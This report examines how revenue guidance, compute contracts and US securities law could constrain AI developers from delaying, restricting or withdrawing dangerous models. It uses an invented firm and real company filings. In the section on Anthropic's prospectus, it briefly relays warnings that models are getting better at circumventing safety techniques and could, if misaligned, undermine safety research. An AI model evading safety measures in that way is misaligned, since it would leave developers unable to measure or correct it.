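# Public financial guidance and AI companies' freedom to pause or scale back

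## What is financial guidance, and how could it conflict with an AI pause?

Financial guidance is a company's own public forecast of its revenue, profit, spending or output. Companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange issue it to give investors a view of the coming quarter or year, since a share's price depends mostly on future profits. SIX's *Financial Guidance*, a handbook page from the operator of the Swiss stock exchange, defines it as "the official financial projections of listed companies". US law does not require companies to give guidance, as Rosenberg's *What Is Guidance and How Should Investors React?* (2026) explains, and those that do usually publish a range instead of a single figure.

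Developers of advanced AI models also say that they may hold back, restrict or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Such a decision, called a pause here, can range from a few weeks of extra testing to the end of a development programme, and most pauses cost money at some point. If the company has already told investors how much money to expect, its managers must weigh the danger against both the lost sales and the prospect of missing that public forecast.

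Guidance covers more than the forecasts of next quarter's earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) that people commonly associate with it. Call, Hribar and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Managers' Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance*, surveyed 357 managers at companies on US exchanges, most of them investor-relations officers or finance chiefs. About 83% worked for companies that give guidance. Among those companies, 64% forecast sales, 47% capital spending and 46% some version of earnings per share. Annual forecasts were more common (81%) than quarterly ones (44%) or forecasts covering several years (30%). FCLTGlobal, a nonprofit that promotes long-term investment, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2026 that the share of large US companies issuing quarterly earnings-per-share guidance had dropped from nearly 50% in 2004 to about 21% in 2024. An AI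 company's annual revenue forecast is therefore at least as likely to matter as a quarterly profit target.

### One forecast, from February to May

Quarterly revenue is the simplest example. Larkspur is an invented AI developer with listed shares. In January, its finance department adds up the business units' sales projections and gets $2.10 billion for January through March, including $200 million that depends on a new model going on sale on March 1. The $2.10 billion total is an internal target that no outsider sees.

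On February 5 Larkspur announces its results for the previous quarter, together with guidance of $1.95 billion to $2.05 billion for the current one. Management has deliberately set the range below its own expectation. This is common. Of the managers whose companies forecast earnings, 60% told Call and colleagues that their internal projection was very likely to lie in the upper half of the published range or above it. One described a company with an internal budget of $3.00 a share that would start the year with a forecast of $2.90, raise it slightly each quarter and end up beating it by three cents. The finance chief approves the forecast at 95% of the companies and the chief executive at 91%, but the board or one of its committees approves it at only about half.

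Analysts at banks and research firms now adjust their forecasts. The average forecast, called the consensus estimate, moves to $2.02 billion. Some data services use the median instead, according to a research guide from Baruch College. Analysts would publish a consensus for Larkspur even if the company gave no guidance.

In late February, Larkspur's testers find that the new model can help an unskilled user break into hospital networks. The company holds the model back for more testing, which delays the launch past the end of March. In May it reports revenue of $1.90 billion. This may be well above the figure for a year earlier, but the share price already reflected a forecast of about $2.02 billion, so the shares fall.

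Investors also react to Larkspur's next forecast, which can outweigh its results. In January 2026 the chipmaker Intel beat analysts' estimates, but its shares fell by more than a tenth because its guidance disappointed. Rosenberg reports that Intel's executives blamed manufacturing limits rather than weak demand, but some investors thought the company should have prepared better. A safety delay resembles that case in one respect, since customers want the product and the company cannot yet supply it. But Rosenberg also writes that investors are often more forgiving of isolated misfortunes, such as a plant fire or a recall. They might see a pause the same way.

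### Figures that resemble guidance

News coverage of AI companies mixes guidance with several other large numbers. A delay affects each of them differently.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Larkspur's number | Effect of the delayed launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Management, in public | $1.95–2.05 billion for the quarter | Revenue is $50 million below the range |
| Consensus estimate | Outside analysts | $2.02 billion for the quarter | Revenue is $120 million below it |
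| Internal target | Management, in private | $2.10 billion for the quarter | Revenue is $200 million below it |
| Run-rate revenue | Latest month times twelve | $7.8 billion, from March revenue of $650 million | Would have been $10.2 billion |
| Backlog | Signed customer contracts | $6 billion over three years | Same total, with some of it earned later |
| Compute commitment | Contracts with suppliers of computing capacity | $20 billion over five years | None: about $1 billion still falls due each quarter |

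Run-rate revenue describes the recent past, but readers tend to take it as a forecast. It also magnifies short-term changes in revenue. One month without the new model costs Larkspur $200 million but lowers its headline run-rate by $2.4 billion. US accounting rules do not define the measure, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a post from a firm that deals in private companies' shares, notes that some companies annualize revenue and others annualize new bookings.

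Backlog, which accountants report as remaining performance obligations, is revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned. A pause usually postpones this revenue, unless the contracts let customers leave. A compute commitment is an agreement by the company to pay for computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at roughly $800 billion. A company with such commitments has a strong reason to keep selling, even if it has never published a forecast.

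Companies show internal projections to banks and private investors when they raise money, and journalists sometimes obtain them. These projections may create obligations to particular financiers, but they are not guidance, because the company has not publicly issued them.

### The forms a pause can take

Anthropic's share prospectus describes risk assessments that may lead the company to delay a release, restrict access to a model or withhold it from general use, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). The other ways to pause or scale back are to take a model off the market and to stop work on a future one. These measures reduce revenue at very different times.

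When a company tests a new model for longer, it misses the sales the model would have made during the delay. How much of that revenue falls in the current quarter depends on the planned launch date. If Larkspur had planned its launch for March 30, a three-week delay would barely have affected the March figures. The company still receives much of the money later, unless customers sign with a competitor in the meantime.

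The company can limit a release to selected customers and keep part of the revenue. It can also put a model on general sale with strict safeguards, which make the model refuse more requests. Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards on two of its models after customers raised concerns about the number of refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

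Withdrawal is the most expensive form in the short run because it removes revenue the company already earns. If Larkspur takes its main existing model, which brings in $500 million a month, off the market on March 1, it loses $500 million that quarter, two and a half times the cost of the late launch. A government can force the same loss. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's two most powerful models. Although such an order is hard to tell apart from a company's own pause from the outside, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from that month, distinguishes the two because a pause that a company governs itself would apply to building the next model and take effect before release.

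By contrast, if Larkspur stops training a model it meant to sell next year, its revenue this quarter does not change. It loses revenue in later years, and it keeps paying for computing capacity in the meantime. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that the company has discussed pauses of roughly this sort, to leave time for safety work as its models reach new levels of capability (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026).

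Whether a pause conflicts with guidance depends partly on how far ahead the guidance looks. Withdrawing a model, or delaying a launch planned for early in the quarter, could cause a company to miss a quarterly revenue forecast, but halting training would have almost no effect on that quarter's revenue. A forecast of revenue three years out is more likely to conflict with a halt in training, because it assumes models that do not yet exist. A company that stops training may also spend less than it forecast, but investors may not mind. Microsoft's shares fell more than 10% in January 2026 when its spending plans turned out higher than investors liked.

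### The claim, and two others close to it

This report examines the claim that a forecast made before a danger is known makes the danger harder to respond to. Larkspur's managers set their guidance range on February 5, assuming a March 1 launch. Three weeks later that assumption was no longer valid, and holding the model back also meant missing their published guidance.

Managers expect missing their guidance to harm their companies. Call and colleagues asked managers what would very likely follow if earnings came in below their guidance range. Of those surveyed, 70% named lower credibility for later forecasts, 59% more scrutiny from analysts, 56% a significant fall in the share price and 41% more scrutiny from the board. Only 10% named a lawsuit. Some interviewees said that employees' pay at their companies depends on results relative to the published target. The survey results are expectations,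 not measured losses, and they concern earnings, whereas an AI company may well forecast only revenue.

Management can also revise or retract a forecast, which limits how much the forecast constrains a pause. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, 44% of the surveyed managers' companies retracted theirs. But when only one company retracts its forecast, investors tend to suspect that its business is weak, according to a Schwab strategist whom Rosenberg quotes.

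This claim is different from the simpler one that pausing loses sales. Larkspur's delay costs $200 million in revenue for the quarter whether or not anyone forecast it. Safety positions can also reduce a company's revenue for reasons unrelated to guidance. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* recounts that when Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic said the designation could jeopardize billions of dollars of revenue.

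Another related claim is that listed companies face general pressure for profit. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, made this claim about Anthropic in November 2026, when the company was planning its first public share sale. Altman had made a similar point about OpenAI in September 2026, when he called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given events in AI safety. Both may be right, but neither point is about forecasts. A listed company that gives no guidance still has shareholders, a consensus estimate to meet and results to report. FCLTGlobal urged the US regulator to keep the same distinction between mandatory reports on the past and voluntary forecasts.

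Sharma comes closest to the claim about guidance itself. He imagines a chief executive facing a launch delay: the safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects the quarter to fall short. He argues that before a board approves any launch, it should have the finance chief model how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer obligations, cash, guidance and pay. A pause would affect the bills, obligations and cash even if the company had published no forecast. Publishing a forecast adds only the effects on guidance and on any pay that depends on the forecast figure.

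That added cost could even be negative. Quinto (2020), in *Are Critics Right About Quarterly Earnings Guidance?*, describes two possibilities, that guidance may focus managers on a short-term number, or that it may relieve pressure on them by lowering analysts' forecasts to a level the company can beat. Without guidance, analysts might have expected $2.15 billion from Larkspur, and revenue of $1.90 billion would have fallen short by $250 million instead of $120 million. The cushion in management's guidance range also helps. If the delay had cost $100 million instead of $200 million, Larkspur could have paused and still met its guidance, with revenue of $2.00 billion.

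### The test

Guidance affected a decision if the company would have decided differently had it not published the forecast. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, made a similar point in 2018 when he complained that managers who feel obliged to meet a forecast "may do things that they wouldn't otherwise have done" (quoted in Rosenberg).

For many decisions, the guidance will make no difference. This is true if the testers' findings are so grave that Larkspur's board would hold the model back regardless of the financial loss. It is also true if the board would release the model rather than give up $200 million in sales, though the company then has a problem that better disclosure practice will not fix. The guidance can change whether the company pauses only if the board would accept the lost sales alone but not the lost sales and a missed forecast together. It may also affect smaller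 choices. For example, a company might cut a test from six weeks to three so that the launch falls inside the quarter, or restrict a model that it would otherwise have withdrawn.

Quinto says the main limitation of her research is that she cannot observe how a company that gave guidance would have performed without it. Instead, she compares companies that give guidance with similar ones that don't, and looks at companies before and after they start giving it. For a single decision at an AI company, the most direct evidence would be internal, such as minutes or messages in which managers discuss the published guidance while deciding what to do about the danger.

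## What have AI companies told investors to expect?

The most specific forecasts in the AI industry come from publicly traded technology companies that develop AI models or rent out the computers that run them. Anthropic, whose shares began trading on November 19, 2026, has given investors its past results, contracts and a long list of risks. OpenAI is still private and shows its projections to financiers.

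### Forecasts from the technology groups

Microsoft and Amazon issued guidance in the last week of October 2026, along with their results for July through September. Microsoft's results release, *FY27 Q1*, contains no forecast because the company gives its guidance on a call with analysts. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reported Meta's spending plans and the forecasts that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, gave on that call. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) has Amazon's forecast ranges for the holiday quarter. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*, covered Amazon's capital spending (purchases of long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and their chips). Amazon (2026) published a longer-term projection for its cloud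 unit, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

| Company | What it forecast | Period | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Revenue | October–December 2026 | $96.0–97.1 billion | Herrera |
| Microsoft | Capital spending | 2026 | About $170 billion | Herrera |
| Amazon | Sales | October–December 2026 | $240–247 billion | Xinhua |
| Amazon | Operating income | October–December 2026 | $28.5–33.5 billion | Xinhua |
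| Amazon | Capital spending | 2026 | About $220 billion | D'Innocenzio |
| Amazon | AWS revenue growth | 2027 and 2028 | Over 40% each year | Amazon |
| Meta | Capital spending | 2026 | Up to $145 billion | Herrera |

Microsoft's revenue guidance leaves it little room. The range is $1.1 billion wide, about 1% of the total, compared with 5% for the invented company Larkspur. Microsoft's revenue beat the consensus estimate by about $1.6 billion in the July–September quarter, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). A shortfall of the same size would put revenue well below the new range. But the range covers all Microsoft products, including Windows licenses and video games, so strong sales elsewhere could make up for a delayed AI product.

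Amazon's forecast ranges are wider, at about 3% of the midpoint for sales and 16% for operating income (profit before interest and tax). AWS brought in 23% of Amazon's sales in the third quarter but 63% of its operating income. If a pause reduced AWS's AI business, it would therefore mainly affect operating income, where Amazon's wider range allows for a larger shortfall.

If a company lowers its guidance to leave room for safety delays, its shares may fall before any delay happens. Amazon's shares fell more than 5% in after-hours trading on October 29, even though AWS had just had its fastest growth in nearly five years. Investors were looking at the retail business, D'Innocenzio reported, and overall results were below analysts' expectations. The midpoint of the new sales range was also lower than analysts had forecast, according to 鲍's (2026) account of Amazon's call with analysts, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

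An AI pause might cost Microsoft and Amazon less than the size of their AI business suggests, because both also sell access to other companies' models. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai, among others. If one developer withdrew a model, many customers could switch to another on the same service, and Amazon would keep much of the revenue. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts he expected six to eight comparable leading models to coexist within two or three years and most businesses to use several of them.

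Both companies are also short of computing capacity. Hood told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, and Jassy had said in the summer that even $220 billion of spending would not meet all of the year's demand. If a model is withdrawn during a shortage, a cloud provider can rent the computers that ran it to other customers. The model's developer doesn't have that fallback if its models are most of what it sells.

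### Spending forecasts

Companies can miss a spending forecast more comfortably than a revenue forecast. Hood's figure of about $170 billion was slightly below the $175 billion Microsoft had earlier expected to spend in 2026. The company spent $45.2 billion in the July–September quarter, when analysts had expected nearly $51 billion, and Hood said this was partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Microsoft's shares rose about 2.5% in after-hours trading that day. Most of that rise was probably due to the 48% growth of its cloud business, Azure, but the lower spending did not prevent it.

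Higher spending has caused companies more trouble with investors. Meta's shares fell in October after it said that its capital spending would rise to as much as $145 billion and that its quarterly free cash flow, the cash left over after expenses and investment, had turned negative. The same month, Google's parent, Alphabet, reported slower growth than analysts expected and more than $51 billion in quarterly spending on property and equipment. Its shares dropped sharply the next day. Herrera put the combined 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at more than $700 billion. The forecasts from Amazon, Microsoft and Meta total about $535 billion, which would leave $165 billion or more for Alphabet.

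These reactions suggest that a halt in training would not upset investors merely because the company spent less than forecast. Equipment the company has already bought is a harder problem. About 75% of Microsoft's capital spending now goes to short-lived assets such as processors, up from half a year earlier, according to 财联社. A data center building keeps most of its value through a pause of several months, but chips lose value quickly, so leaving them idle wastes a larger part of their useful life.

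Amazon raised its 2026 spending forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion in July, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive. In October, it told analysts that spending would rise significantly again in 2027. Over the 12 months to September, it spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in.

### Amazon's projections for 2028 and beyond

Jassy defended this spending by projecting in the October results release that AWS revenue would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, nearly doubling in two years. On the call, as 鲍 reports, he said that a business with $184 billion in annualized revenue and that rate of growth had to keep investing to stay in the lead. He also expected AWS to pass $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years.

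Few companies of Amazon's size forecast growth so far ahead, and a projection for 2028 covers the period when a halt to training today would begin to affect sales. But it constrains managers less than a quarterly range does, because Amazon has two years to revise it and Jassy attached no fixed date to his remark about $1 trillion. In the release, he wrote even more tentatively that Amazon "may have two" businesses of that size.

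The projection also depends only partly on future models. Jassy explained that customers move their software and data to AWS, run AI on that data, and then need more ordinary computing and storage. Customers could do much of this with existing models. If the leading developers stopped training new models for a year, AWS would probably grow more slowly than Jassy projected, but still grow.

Amazon also gave investors one launch date, the end of 2027, when it intends to start selling its own AI chip, Trainium, outside AWS. A safety problem with a particular model would be unlikely to delay the launch.

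### Backlog and compute commitments

Microsoft's backlog from business customers rose 73% in a year to $677 billion, and AWS's more than doubled to $578 billion. These totals come from signed contracts rather than forecasts, and investors use them to judge whether the spending on data centers will pay off.

AI developers are the customers in some of those contracts. Anthropic has promised to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing capacity between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly, the payments would be about $570 million a month. A pause at Anthropic would not reduce what the company owes, so it would matter to Microsoft's investors mainly if it lasted long enough to make them doubt that Anthropic could pay.

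Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to all its suppliers at roughly $800 billion, which is nearly 12 years of revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. He expects the company to need more capacity than this. He also counts $131 billion on hand, about a sixth of the total commitments and almost three times the Microsoft minimum. With that much money, Anthropic could absorb a launch delay of a few weeks or months, but not years without growth, because it signed these contracts on the assumption that its revenue would keep rising quickly.

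Compute commitments are a bigger obstacle to a long halt than guidance is. Managers can revise a forecast quickly if they accept a fall in the share price. But they can only get out of a compute contract if the supplier consents or another customer takes over the capacity. Such a customer may be easy to find while demand exceeds supply.

### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, with the US securities regulator on October 26. On the cover, it told investors that it is a public benefit corporation. It must balance stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The company thus warned investors before they bought that it may put other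 aims ahead of their returns, although the people who elect its directors will determine much of what that means in practice.

Prospective investors had expectations whether or not the company gave a forecast. In late October Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Mowshowitz called this "not good growth" by Anthropic's standards. He estimated from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that the company's expected value fell by about 4% on the news. He thought the drop would have been larger if people had not already known that Anthropic's models had lost ground to competitors over the summer.

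Anthropic (2026) began its roadshow, a series of meetings with prospective investors, on November 10. It announced the number of shares on offer and a price range of $70 to $78, but gave no forecast of revenue or profit. It is unclear from this announcement whether the company has issued any guidance since trading began. A first forecast would most naturally come with its fourth-quarter results in early 2027.

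Anthropic has been more explicit about safety. The prospectus passage that Sharma described, on risk assessments that may lead the company to delay, restrict or withhold a model, is part of a much longer set of warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages. The company warned that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also told investors that:

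- its models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could undermine that work;
- its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline;
- the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

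An investor who read the filing's second warning closely could expect delays to become more common as models improve. If a company finds it harder to tell whether a model is safe, it will have to test for longer or accept more uncertainty at launch.

Anthropic also disclosed that one of its safety positions could hurt its business. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and a federal appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned that, whichever side finally wins in court, the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protections in their contracts.

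Other parts of the prospectus point toward faster development. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI help build better AI, and the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic would slow frontier model development only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that the company plays down in the filing its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz is a commentator who takes the risk of human extinction from AI very seriously, and another reader might see ordinary legal caution in the same passages. Still, a company that has described self-improving AI as essential to its survival would find it harder to explain halting that research than launching a product late, which it has already warned investors might happen. How far such a warning protects it in court depends on securities law.

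### OpenAI's private figures

OpenAI has no listed shares, so the public learns about its finances mostly from leaks. Two leaks in the autumn of 2026 moved other companies' share prices.

The first came on October 8, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion. Two months earlier, media reports had put the figure at $68 billion. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said the larger figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners, to make it comparable with Anthropic's reported figures, while the smaller one was net revenue. OpenAI also said in the presentation that its annualized revenue had grown 77% during the third quarter.

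The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy share index, was already down that morning. It fell faster after the report and ended the day 1.25% lower, its worst day since mid-August. Oracle, which has multibillion-dollar contracts with OpenAI, lost 5.5%, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 8%. If the anonymous source was right, most of the $18 billion difference came from how the figures were defined, and OpenAI's sales had not dropped.

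The second leak involved a real shortfall. On December 4 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, also from anonymous sources, that OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the fourth quarter, which implies a target of about $62 billion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, adds that OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates annualized revenue. A company can base that number on a quarter, a month or a single day, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

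The Nasdaq fell 2.4% that day, and technology companies in the S&P 500 fell more than 3.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Oracle dropped to its lowest price in more than three years, and CoreWeave was down 12%.

News organizations disagreed about the cause. *The Guardian*, quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), wrote that OpenAI's missed targets had prompted the sell-off. Reuters, in a report published as The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), put the chipmaker Nvidia first among the causes. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8% after a report that it would probably file its quarterly accounts late. The day before, senators had questioned its chief executive about the smuggling of its chips. Investors also had a weak US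 jobs report to consider that morning.

The pattern of losses suggests that OpenAI's shortfall caused some of them, but not all. Most shares outside technology rose, according to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026), so the jobs report is a poor explanation. Nvidia's own troubles can explain its fall and part of the index's decline. They explain the large falls in Oracle and CoreWeave less well than OpenAI's shortfall does, because both companies' revenue depends on AI developers being able to pay for computing. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat. They would probably have fallen too if investors had lost faith in AI as a whole, although some investors may have expected Anthropic to win OpenAI's customers.

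These episodes suggest that a company can face pressure even if it publishes no forecast. OpenAI's fourth-quarter target was internal, but investors in other companies still treated the shortfall as bad news when they heard about it. Publishing guidance might even have softened the reaction, because a listed company that saw its sales flattening in October could have lowered its forecast then and explained why. Investors instead learned of OpenAI's shortfall from unnamed sources, two months into the quarter.

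The immediate losses fell on shareholders of Oracle, CoreWeave and similar companies, but OpenAI is affected when it raises money. Forlini reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after reducing both the amount it sought and its target valuation, and she suggests slower growth as one possible reason. OpenAI also expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned. A person familiar with its finances said it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at that rate. The company plans to list its shares in 2027, so it has a strong reason to show growth before then.

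The *Journal* attributed at least part of the shortfall to a poor reception for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. A safety delay could cause a similar shortfall, because customers would have no new model to buy. Outsiders who saw only the leaked revenue figure would have trouble telling which had happened, unless the company disclosed that it had held a model back.

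## Does securities law hold a company to its forecast?

US securities law does not punish a company for missing a forecast it honestly believed when it made it, whether the cause was a safety pause, a factory fire or weak demand. The law punishes false and misleading statements. Most of the legal risk in a pause therefore comes from what the company's managers say about the launch and the quarter, especially once they know about the delay.

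### False statements, half-truths and silence

The main antifraud rule is Rule 10b-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It prohibits untrue statements of material fact, as well as omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. Investors who sue under it must show that the speaker meant to deceive them or, in most courts, was at least reckless. They must also show that they lost money because of the deception.

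A fact is material if a reasonable investor would weigh it in deciding whether to buy or sell. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that publicly denied merger talks while they were going on, the Supreme Court applied this test to uncertain events. Courts consider both how likely such an event is and how large its effect would be. Suppose a company with $20 billion in quarterly revenue sees a 10% chance that safety tests will delay a launch worth $1.5 billion that quarter. The expected loss is $150 million, less than 1% of revenue, and probably not material. Once the company decides to delay, the loss is nearly certain and comes to 7.5% of revenue, which most investors would want to know.

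However, a company does not have to disclose a fact just because it is material. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) shows how much a company can leave unsaid without facing a private fraud suit. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a type of fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, and its shares fell 41%.

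Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had broken Item 303, an SEC rule that requires companies to report known trends and uncertainties reasonably likely to materially affect their revenue or income. The Supreme Court held unanimously that breaking Item 303 is not enough for a private suit under the part of Rule 10b-5 that Moab relied on. Investors must point to a statement by the company that the omission made misleading. The SEC can still penalize a company for the omission itself.

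For an AI company, this distinction depends on small choices of wording. A quarterly report that doesn't mention a withheld model may break Item 303, but shareholders would struggle to sue over the omission. If the report also says that new models will drive growth in the second half of the year, the omission makes that statement a half-truth, and shareholders can sue over it.

Another SEC rule, Regulation FD, requires a listed company that gives material information to analysts, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, to give the public the same information. It must do so simultaneously if the disclosure was intentional, and within about a day if it was accidental. Microsoft, for example, could not have told a favored fund that its quarter was going badly without also telling the public. The rule has an exception for people who agree to keep the information confidential, and only the SEC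 can enforce it. It doesn't cover private companies, so OpenAI could show its revenue figures to prospective investors in the autumn of 2026 without publishing them.

### The safe harbor for forecasts

Congress gave forecasts extra protection in 1995, because companies feared that every missed target would lead to a lawsuit. The provision, the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, is known as the safe harbor. It covers forward-looking statements, which include projections of revenue, earnings and capital spending, management's plans for its products, and the assumptions behind any of these. In a private lawsuit, a company can use the safe harbor in either of two main ways:

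- It can show that it labeled the statement as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" about the important factors that could make the results differ.
- It can win because the plaintiff fails to prove that an executive who made or approved the statement actually knew it was false or misleading. Recklessness is not enough.

Several federal appeals courts treat these as independent defenses, so good warnings can protect a forecast even if the plaintiff argues that management knew better. But a warning has to be accurate to be meaningful. In a 2015 case about Harman, a maker of car audio and navigation systems, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a company can't rely on cautionary language that is misleading in light of what has already happened.

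An AI developer that wants to keep the freedom to pause should therefore mention safety delays specifically when it gives guidance. Larkspur, the invented developer with the $2 billion quarter, could have written in February that its forecast assumed a March 1 launch and that unfinished security tests might delay the launch. A general remark that "results may vary" would give Larkspur much less protection in court.

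The safe harbor applies only to private suits, so the SEC can still act. A company loses the protection for three years after certain orders against it for securities fraud. The company must also be reporting to the SEC already when it makes the forecast, which rules out OpenAI. A private company has to rely on "bespeaks caution", an older doctrine from court decisions under which adequate warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. The law firm Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that this defense is open to both public and private companies.

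For Anthropic, the most relevant gap was the exclusion of initial public offerings. A parallel provision, the U.S. Code's *§ 77z–2*, covers suits under the Securities Act of 1933 and also excludes these offerings. Section 11 of the 1933 act makes a company liable for material errors in the registration statement for a share sale, and investors do not have to prove intent to deceive. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot. Section 11 also covers some omissions that Rule 10b-5 does not, because it applies when a company leaves out a material fact it was required to include.

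A forecast in an offering prospectus is therefore much riskier than the same forecast three months later. The law professor Amanda Rose told the SEC that the exclusion in practice prevents "nearly all public disclosure of management projections" in these offerings. This is probably one reason Anthropic announced a price range in November without a revenue forecast. If the company gives guidance with its fourth-quarter results in early 2027, it can use the safe harbor. The rules kept guidance from adding pressure during the share sale, but they stop discouraging forecasts just as investors begin to expect them every quarter.

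### Whether an old forecast must be updated

Courts distinguish between correcting a statement and updating it. A company that learns that a statement of fact was wrong when it was made has to correct it. If Larkspur told investors in February that its model had passed every security test, and then learned that a tester had misread the results, it would have to say so. But federal appeals courts have disagreed about what a company must do if its forecast was reasonable in February but events have made it outdated by March.

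*Backman v. Polaroid* (1990) concerned Polavision, an instant home-movie system that sold badly. Investors argued that Polaroid should have told them more, and a jury agreed. The full First Circuit, the appeals court for much of New England, overturned the verdict. But it wrote that if a company makes an accurate statement with a clear forward-looking meaning that investors would rely on, and circumstances then change, the company may need to disclose more.

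In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), the Seventh Circuit in Chicago took a narrower view of a company's duty to revise its statements. Cummins had redesigned its engines, and the warranty costs were higher than it had projected. The court accepted that companies have a duty to correct misstatements of past fact, but refused to make them revise projections that later events had proved wrong.

*In re Burlington Coat Factory* (1997) is the closest of the three cases to ordinary guidance. The retailer's chief accounting officer had said he was comfortable with analysts' earnings estimates, which turned out to be too high. The Third Circuit held that an ordinary earnings forecast implies only that the company made it reasonably and in good faith, not that the company will keep investors informed as the quarter goes on. The court said a narrow duty to update could exist when a change would transform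 the company, as a takeover might.

A launch delay of a few weeks looks like the ordinary business risk in *Burlington*. A decision to withdraw the company's main product, or to stop developing advanced models altogether, is closer to the exception, so the duty to update is probably stronger for more drastic pauses. The 1995 safe harbor did not settle the disagreement, because it specifies only that the provision itself creates no duty to update. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) advises that whether a company needs to update its guidance depends on the facts and circumstances.

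Companies must report to the SEC on a schedule, and Item 303 applies to those reports. A large company's quarterly report is due 40 days after the quarter ends. Reports could become less frequent, because the SEC proposed in May 2026 to let companies file half-yearly instead, as Dunshee (2026), a securities lawyer, explains. Stock exchanges ask for faster disclosure. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, requires companies to disclose material information promptly, but lets them wait in some circumstances if they can keep the matter confidential. An exchange can discipline a company that breaks this rule, but shareholders generally cannot sue over it.

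### Warning that a delay "may" happen after it has

Companies protect themselves with lists of risks, but these lists can mislead investors. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business. By then it knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly harvested data from millions of users. Facebook's shares fell in 2018 when the public learned that the firm had continued to misuse the data, and investors sued immediately (Rubens, Kramer and Liu, 2025).

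A district court dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived part of it in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). The majority held that shareholders had adequately alleged that the warning was false, because Facebook had presented something that had already happened as a possibility. The judges thought a reasonable investor would have seen the risk as "merely conjectural", according to *Ninth Circuit Revives in Part Facebook Privacy-Related Suit* (2023), a post on The D&O Diary, a blog about lawsuits against directors and officers. The judges added that such a warning can mislead even if the company doesn't yet know how much harm will follow.

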